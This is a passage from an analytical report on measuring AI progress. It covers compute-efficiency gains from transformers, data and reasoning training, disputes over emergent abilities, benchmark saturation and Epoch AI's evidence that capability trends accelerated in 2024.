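These changes feature heavily in textbooks on the modern transformer, but none of them alone halves the computing needed. Their gains also overlap, so the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate ones. Gundlach's team built a "retro" transformer with four older components and multiplied the separate gains to get an expected 3.55-fold improvement for the modern version, but the actual improvement was 1.33-fold. Starting from the type of network that came before the transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the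 combined gain was 7.9.

The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the overlap is uncertain. When the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the gain over the retro transformer was 2.7, much closer to the expected 3.55.

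Some improvements are hard to test on such a small model, so the team took estimates for them from other papers: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with scale

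The missing gains could appear only in larger models. To test this, Gundlach's team compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The team trained both kinds in a range of sizes, the largest with under 30 million parameters, and measured how quickly the excess loss fell as computing grew.

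The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows as the models improve. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to that of the modern one. Most of the improvements since 2017 therefore seem to save about the same proportion of computing at any scale, while the transformer itself saves a larger proportion as models grow.

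The earlier fit by Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain at only 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. But their formula gave every transformer the same proportional reduction in loss, so the estimated gain could grow only slightly with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 arithmetic operations to 7.2 at 10^25.

The other scale-dependent improvement is what Gundlach's team calls Chinchilla rebalancing, the correction that Hoffmann's team made to Kaplan's advice on model size. Following Kaplan's advice wasted little compute near the scale of his experiments, but the waste increased as models grew. Gundlach's team derived a formula that gives the waste as a factor of about 1.2 for a training run of 10^20 operations, 3.7 for 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 for 10^24. These figures assume that developers were following Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

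The team then extended the measured trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, its figure for the training of notable models in 2023.

| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

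Because the factors multiply, it is natural to measure each one's share of the total gain in logarithms, and on that scale the transformer and the rebalancing together account for 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the team suggests that better data, better tokenisation, many small improvements or errors in its own exponents could explain the gap.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

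Suppose an old method has an excess loss of A ÷ C^a, where C is the computing used, and a new method has an excess loss of B ÷ C^b, with b larger than a. To reach the same loss, the old method needs an amount C_old and the new one needs C_new, so that

A ÷ C_old^a = B ÷ C_new^b

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by the result gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C_old ÷ C_new = (A ÷ B)^(1/b) × C_old^(1 − a/b)

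If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with computing. The measured values are 0.067 for a and 0.093 for b, so the exponent is 0.28 and the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the old method's computing. In terms of the new method's computing, which is what a developer pays for, the exponent is b/a − 1, or 0.39, and the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase.

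For a simpler example, suppose the exponents are 0.06 and 0.08 and both methods do equally well with one unit of computing. A developer switches to the new method in year 0 and then quadruples its computing every year.

| Year | Computing used | Computing the old method would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 256 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 256 | 1,625 | 6.3 |

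The gain grows exponentially, by 59% every year. Anyone who compares each year's model with the old method will record four years of steady progress in algorithms, although the developer has invented nothing since year 0. The regularity comes from the computing budget, which has grown about 4.1 times a year among notable AI models.

The experiments suggest that something like this happened. Gundlach's team estimates the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold at 2017 computing levels. The same comparison for 2023 gives about 1,700-fold, after removing the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. The advantage therefore grew about 22-fold in six years, or 67% a year, although the two designs being compared stayed the same.

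The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference method. In the example, a comparison with the new method would show a gain of exactly 1 every year, which means no progress. Gundlach's team illustrates this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary "dense" transformers, which use the whole network for every token, because the team assumes a constant twofold advantage over them. To interpret a claim that algorithms improve threefold a year, a forecaster needs to know the older method and the scale used in the comparison.

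Groups with small budgets, such as university labs that train small models, have gained far less from the inventions that made large companies' training runs thousands of times more efficient. For a training run of 10^16 operations, Gundlach's team estimates that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives over ten years.

### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

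*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which considers how far AI could improve itself if computing power stopped growing, treats it as conclusively shown that past efficiency gains were larger at large scales. That seems too strong for experiments on models this small. The reconstruction extrapolates their results across five or six orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023, and nobody has trained an LSTM with that much computing power to check.

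The two exponents differ by only 0.026, so small errors in them matter a great deal over such a distance. When Gundlach's team made this difference 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical fit is tight, so the bigger risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs well. A better training recipe might make the LSTM's line steeper and remove much of the gap. The gap could also be larger than measured, because the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer ones.

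The estimate of how much each invention contributed is more secure than the estimate of the total gain. The transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing supplied most of the gain in every variation the team tried. Other researchers have also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs, including in speech recognition. The ablations support the same conclusion without extrapolation, since they show that the well-known small improvements help little at small scale. The benefits of some of those improvements may also grow with scale, but too slowly for the team's small models to reveal it.

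Mixture-of-experts designs seem to bring larger efficiency gains at larger scales. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage over dense designs grows as a power of the computing used in training. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations. To check this, they trained a model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token on a trillion tokens, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 operations, so the growth rate is unsettled.

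Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 11,800, roughly half of the original 22,000. Three scale-dependent changes would then account for about 97% of the logarithmic gain. These figures are too high for the period up to 2023, because some of the better ways of scaling these models came later. But they suggest that Gundlach's team may have given too much credit to improvements that save the same proportion at every scale, and too little to those whose savings vary with scale.

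### Better data

None of these experiments varied the training data, and the fit by Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better algorithms. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the gains. Developers used to train on roughly cleaned web pages, but they now filter their text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text generated by other models. Ho notes in his review that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

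Patel and Han tested the idea directly in September 2026. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the different combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text runs from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out the most useful pages. Loss depends on the text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests instead. At 10^19 operations, they got the factors of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

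Data therefore improved efficiency by about 51% a year and recipes by 24%. Multiplying the two gains over the six years would give a factor of 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a factor of only about 15, or 57% a year. Gundlach's team found the same kind of overlap among components of the transformer. Because of this overlap, combining separate estimates for data and algorithms will tend to overstate their joint effect.

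The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han tested only transformer recipes, so their comparison begins after the switch to transformers, the most important change in Gundlach's study. Both studies found that later changes to the transformer saved only modest amounts of computing at small scale. A reasonable reading is that the switch dominated efficiency gains up to 2023, and that better data has mattered more than better recipes since then, at least for small models.

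The gain from filtering data may shrink in larger models, however. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five common filters to it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, often repeating the same text many times. The smallest models did better with most of the filters than without them. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Large models even learned from documents whose words were in random order.

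Filtering thus helps small models most, the opposite of the transformer. It is still useful today. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of a 240-trillion-token archive without filtering might become the best choice only at around 10^30 operations, at least a thousand times more than current training runs use. But the factor of 12.0 comes from runs of 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han themselves expect data quality to matter less in larger models. They also point out that most of their collections are selections from the same web archive, and developers can't keep improving those selections forever.

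Synthetic data could extend the supply, but it makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early language model that learned from a larger "teacher" model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computing. The usual calculation counts this as a more than 30-fold efficiency gain, but leaves out the computing used to train the teacher. The technique greatly reduces the computing needed to catch up with an existing model, but a developer at the frontier has no better model to use as a teacher.

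Ho gives weight to both explanations in his review. He doubts that scale dependence can account for the most recent progress, because models kept improving through a year in which training compute grew little. Better data is a more plausible explanation for that year. It also looks more like steady refinement, since many people can try filters and mixtures with few resources and keep whatever works.

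### Reasoning training

The estimates so far cover pretraining, so they miss the later training that produces reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from that later training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They plotted the test scores of OpenAI's earlier models against the computing used to train them and fitted an S-curve. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training computing to match the reasoning model o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 20% more training computing.

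Ho and Berg's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training, across several tests and pairs of models, is tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. At the pace of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a tenfold gain takes a little over two years. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training may have been a bigger improvement than the transformer, at least on these tests. That is plausible if the transformer's gain was 7.2-fold, but not if it was 77-fold in 2017 and in the hundreds by 2023.

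A tenfold gain from reasoning is also a different kind of saving, because the developer needs less compute for training but uses more every time somebody runs the model. Longer thinking made the output of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10 to 20 times longer. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of that model's gain came from the extra thinking and half from the training. The gain was large in mathematics, where a computer can check answers, and close to zero on about a tenth of the tests, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. This unevenness affects how sharply the trend on each benchmark changed when reasoning models arrived.

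The benefit of reasoning training probably depends on scale too, although nobody has measured how. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds, so training GPT-2 to reason this way would probably have achieved little. If so, the method could only become valuable after years of larger training runs and better data had produced models that solved some problems unaided. Its effect therefore depended on that earlier refinement, even though it appears on a timeline as a single invention.

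### Small inventions that made large scale possible

Counting inventions gives a very different impression from measuring their gains. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 separate pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more compute to develop than training GPT-2 did. This is consistent with many people across a large field finding useful improvements, though the list doesn't show how much each one improved efficiency.

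Compute-equivalent gain also misses much of what these inventions do. FlashAttention, for example, moves far less data in and out of memory during a central step of the transformer. The result of that step is mathematically the same and training finishes sooner, but the number of operations hardly changes, so the gain is about 1. Methods for dividing a model among thousands of chips also have a gain of about 1. Other changes stop large training runs from breaking down partway through, a benefit that a test on a 3.6-million-parameter model would not show.

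Patel and Han therefore warn against dismissing the work on models because its factor was only 3.7. They argue that its main value was to make much more computing usable. This also qualifies Gundlach's result. A few inventions produced most of the measured saving, but the transformer's advantage reached the hundreds only because developers could train it at the scale of 2023, and they could do that because of many other inventions that barely register in the measure.

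Scale dependence also makes important inventions hard to recognise. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a researcher with a modest budget could reasonably have rejected the better design. A fair test must compare how quickly two methods improve as they are scaled up, which takes several training runs of each. Forethought adds that the test gets easier over time, because a growing advantage eventually shows up even in a crude experiment.

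The timing of a discovery can therefore determine whether it looks like a wave or like refinement. Developers adopted the transformer when training runs were fairly small, and much of its advantage arrived gradually as they scaled up. If they had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and then switched, the reconstruction implies a sudden 352-fold efficiency gain, equal to more than five and a half years of progress at a halving time of eight months.

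## Whether abilities jump, bend or climb steadily

Most people notice particular skills, such as adding numbers or proving theorems, but estimates of efficiency gains don't show when AI systems will acquire them. Scores for single skills often jump, while scores that combine many skills climb more steadily. Even the combined scores began rising much faster in 2024.

### Skills that appeared suddenly

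Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which a skill seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of scores against training compute, the line stays near the level of random guessing over a wide range and then rises steeply, so someone who extended the flat part would not have predicted the rise.

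| Skill | Models | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering trick questions truthfully | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing at the last skill in the table, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training was the cause. They proposed a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM then succeeded without any such change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. This case shows that a complete failure can be a poor sign of what a method will do at a larger scale, though people who expect breakthroughs often point to such failures in current models.

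Some techniques also became useful only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only when the model had been trained with at least about 10^23 operations. Training models to follow instructions improved larger models' performance on unfamiliar tasks but made smaller models worse at them. Wei and colleagues stressed that these thresholds are not fixed, since better data or training can enable a smaller model to learn the same skill.

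### How scoring can create a jump

In their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A test of addition usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When the team counted correct digits instead, scores rose gradually as models got larger, as Quanta Magazine explains.

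Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent and the model never repairs them, its chance of success is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or p^n. For a task with 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 4% |
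| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model gets three more steps right on average, but its chance of completing the task rises about thirtyfold. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

Small tests can also miss early progress. A model that solves one problem in 200 will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a remedy called PassUntil, in which researchers let a model keep trying a problem until it succeeds. They can estimate even a tiny chance of success from the number of attempts, and then use results from small models to predict how larger ones will do.

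Wei and colleagues had raised the scoring problem themselves. On six of their tasks, small models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores were still no better than guessing. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

A different objection is that many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program with one fatal bug may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. A model that completes 16 of the 20 steps needed to break into a bank's network has not broken in. The jump in the last column of the table is therefore real for anyone who depends on the result. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that gradual improvement can lie behind such a jump, which gives forecasters something to measure in advance. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* went further and suggested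 that people could perhaps stop worrying about large models with unpredictable abilities. That doesn't follow unless somebody has identified the steps and measured them before the jump.

### Predicting scores on a task

Multiple-choice scoring can also make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 3%, with the rest going to other text. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 1.6, but the larger model still chooses the wrong one. A slightly larger model gives them 24% and 23%, so it chooses the right answer, although the loss has hardly changed.

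Predicting a model's score on a multiple-choice test requires predicting how likely it is to choose each wrong answer as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the wrong answers in five families of models. On a test of school science, the probability of the right answer rose closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That fell to about 40% when the right answer was compared with the listed alternatives, and lower still when answers were simply marked right or wrong. A smoother score that gives credit for partial confidence did not restore the relationship, although smoother scoring had worked for addition.

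Apple researchers had more success by predicting test scores directly from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments and found that a simple formula fitted twelve popular tests:

−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. If the first model's accuracy is 0.01%, the next five models would score 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The same smooth formula describes all six results, but on an ordinary graph the skill seems to appear between the second and fourth models.

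The team fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was two percentage points, though it was almost six points on a test of school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that many scores are predictable over moderate increases in size. But training runs have recently grown about fourfold a year, so a factor of 6.7 covers less than a year and a half of growth. The team also left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because those results were too noisy. The formula is therefore much less useful for predicting when a skill will first appear than for predicting how it will grow once it is visible.

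OpenAI attempted a longer forecast when it predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute. The average across problems followed the prediction, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones. Other researchers have found whole tasks on which performance falls as models grow, or falls and then recovers. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a reliable trend in only a minority of cases, partly because apparently harmless changes to an experiment can completely alter the trend.

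### Some jumps survive better measurement

The strongest recent evidence for real jumps comes from watching models during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting point. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once, which requires it to look back and copy.

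The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, a smooth measure that should remove any jump created only by the scoring method. This probability stayed very low for much of the training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, switched from spreading attention over almost all of those tokens to focusing it on the relevant ones. When the researchers transplanted the later attention patterns into the earlier copy, it immediately gained most of the skill.

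The timing varied widely between runs of the same size, and some smaller models never learned the task. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, usually earlier in training. Across many runs, the share of models with the skill rises gradually with size, even though each model acquires it abruptly. A developer who trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

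These results are in tension with Wang and colleagues' finding that losses on particular tokens dropped at about the same time in repeated runs. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Wang's team studied models of up to 6 billion parameters and the larger models in Baherwani's experiments were more reliable. Baherwani and colleagues also mostly judged a skill by a single example, while a skill that matters in practice usually draws on many patterns. Their work shows that sudden learning does happen inside a model, but not that a frontier model will suddenly learn a skill as broad as running a company.

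The dispute has therefore narrowed but not ended. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that smoother measures remove only some of the jumps. A textbook published in October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still describes the suddenness as contested. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which variable to plot abilities against. Skills correlate more closely with pretraining loss than with the number of parameters, according to work discussed in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, and a skill often appears once loss falls below a particular value. But developers usually learn that value only after some model has passed it.

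### FrontierMath's rise from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

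A steady climb in mathematical ability could produce a rise of more than 90 points in 14 months, even though such a rise looks like a leap. If ability grew at a constant pace and the score followed the standard S-curve, the score would have been about 22% after three and a half months, 59% after seven and 88% after ten and a half. It would have gained 37 points in the second quarter of the period and only 9 in the last. The scores at the start and end can't show whether ability grew steadily or one model made most of the gain.

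FrontierMath shows how short the useful life of a benchmark can be. Scores rose from easy to dismiss to nearly perfect in 14 months, so a mathematician using the benchmark to judge how soon AI could solve research-level problems had only that long to do so. A government that waits for a dangerous skill to reach a noticeable score could have just as little time to respond, whether the ability jumped or climbed steadily.

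### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky, who argued for sudden progress, and Christiano, who argued for gradual progress, tried to find a forecast on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school pupils attempt six difficult problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants win gold medals.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records a bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth. They bet credit rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit,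 because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had.

The rule that the AI must predate the contest prevented a system from winning with answers it had seen in training. Christiano later confirmed on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that a good result on an old contest would not count.

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison noted that both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet, though Christiano's more confident forecast, about the hardest problem, was correct.

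The result is better evidence of how fast AI progressed than of how smoothly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). The gain over the following year was one problem, but the methods changed much more than the score. The 2024 systems relied on translation between ordinary language and a formal proof language and took days over some problems, while the 2025 system worked in ordinary language throughout. Medals also depend on score cutoffs, and each system that won gold would have received silver with one point fewer.

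A single bet between two low probabilities provides little information. If we take the stated probabilities at face value, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky a weight of two-thirds, and someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's would have grown by only about 10%, since both men expected that outcome.

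Even a doubling may be too much. One commenter objected that neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He added that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet hardly tested his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Another commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have given odds above 16%. Christiano's forecast may therefore have failed because he knew too little about the field, whether or not his general theory is right.

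He still said he would take a loss seriously. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt arrival of powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on gradual scaling.

Several such bets would have been more informative, but Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find them. Yudkowsky named some outcomes he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling over four years before the world ends. A bet on that would be hard to settle in time for the winner to benefit.

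### Combined scores accelerated in 2024

Combining many tests can reduce the problems with single ones. Sudden gains on different tasks partly average out, and researchers have found clearer trends in combined results than in separate ones. But a combined score can't show which skill will come next.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated used four combined measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so exponential growth would appear as a straight line and faster growth as an upward bend.

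It then compared eight ways of drawing the trend:

- a single straight line;
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others;
- a line that may bend once;
- five curves that accelerate smoothly, from a very gentle one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not seen. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors on later AI models, then added another result and repeated the test. It relied mainly on the error over the following six months. Epoch also tried four ways of choosing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and checked whether removing a few results changed which curve predicted best.

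Progress had clearly accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, and the two separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started above the old line, and their own line was two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

The two-line description benefits from hindsight. Epoch separated reasoning models from the others after learning that the difference mattered, and nobody could have drawn the second line in the summer of 2024. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it did so in one clean break. This matters for forecasts, because two straight lines imply a constant pace until something else changes, while an accelerating curve implies that each year will bring more progress than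 the last.

### How big was the jump?

The rates of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others come from Epoch AI's figures, updated with data from September 2026. The same figures can be used to measure the one-off jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the fitted line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The line for other models rises by 6.4 points a year before rounding, so the jump equalled about 0.7 years of progress at that rate.

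The scores of individual models give a similar answer. The best model before o1-mini was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 130.0 twelve weeks earlier. o1-mini scored 136.6. By AI Impacts' method, the size of the jump is

(136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 6.4 − 0.23 = 0.8 years

The older, non-reasoning kind of model also caught up with o1-mini within five and a half months of its release. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch counts as a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6 in February 2025.

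This counts as a discontinuity, but a very small one, well below AlexNet's lead of about three or four years. It may be partly noise. Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model of the older kind runs from about 127 to 138 for September 2024, and o1-mini's score falls within it. The first score clearly above the interval came three months later, when the full version of o1 reached 142.7 and the upper limit was by then about 139.

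The change of slope mattered far more than the jump. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year instead of 6, so the faster growth added as much to their lead in about seven months as the initial jump had. After two years, the jump accounted for less than a quarter of the gap between the new and old trend lines. By this report's definitions, 2024 brought a clear trend break and at most a small discontinuity.

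The date of the break depends on the method. In an earlier analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI required the two parts of the trend to meet, which rules out a jump. The best fit bent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. A line that cannot jump may have to steepen early to reach the high scores that follow, so the April date is weak evidence that something had changed before reasoning models arrived. For METR's time horizon, the same kind of fit put the bend in October 2024 and the speed-up at 40%.

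The faster trend has held for most of the time since. But by mid-August 2026, no model in Epoch's data had beaten the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored in June, which left the record about two points below the trend line. That gap is within the normal range, and two months without a record is too short to suggest a slowdown. However, these results don't support the curves that predict even faster growth.

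### Mathematics and code count for a lot

The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately tried to make progress. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

A combined score can hide such a difference. Suppose half the tests in an index cover mathematics and code, where progress speeds up from 6 to 22 points a year, while progress on the other half stays at 6. A simple average would then rise by 14 points a year, the same as the ECI's new rate, even though progress had not sped up on half the tests. The ECI is not a simple average, and nobody has shown that progress is divided this way, but the example shows why a faster rise in the index need not mean faster progress at writing a legal argument or looking after a patient.

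WeirdML is an exception even though it also involves programming. A model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused on such restricted conditions in their recent training. If so, the acceleration may apply mainly to the ways of working that developers train for, rather than to mathematics and code in general. Alternatively, Epoch may have missed a break, since it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

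More tests of hard-to-check work would help settle this, but few existing tests cover enough generations of models. A test easy enough for the models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026. Tests of persuasion, management or scientific judgement also need human graders, whose standards can change over three years.

Even in mathematics and code, the timing doesn't identify the cause. Over the same few months, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, models began writing out long chains of reasoning, and users began using more computing power for each answer. Epoch's label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes, and Epoch's trend lines can't separate their effects.

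## What caused the faster progress of 2025 and 2026

AI developers' internal records help separate the possible causes. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of successive models, and METR reported on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The evidence suggests several causes, which differed by company and year. Reasoning training accounts for most of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025, and a return to larger pretraining runs probably accounts for much of the company's later gains. AI's contribution to AI research is the hardest cause to check, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

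### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI measured the loss of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the results for the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven is uncertain because only a few of the models came out after the bend. METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

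Progress from model to model was more complicated than the two lines suggest. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at predicting text than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was very large. The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually big model from February 2025, whose loss was close to that of GPT-5.5 about a year later. So the first part of the 2026 improvement only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached, and later models went well beyond it.

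Some of the shape may come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. The newsletter says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, the average loss per token goes up, which would hide some real progress in 2024. But this would not produce a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The choice of test text is a more serious worry. If a company adds a lot of code to its training data, its models will improve faster at predicting code than at predicting anything else.

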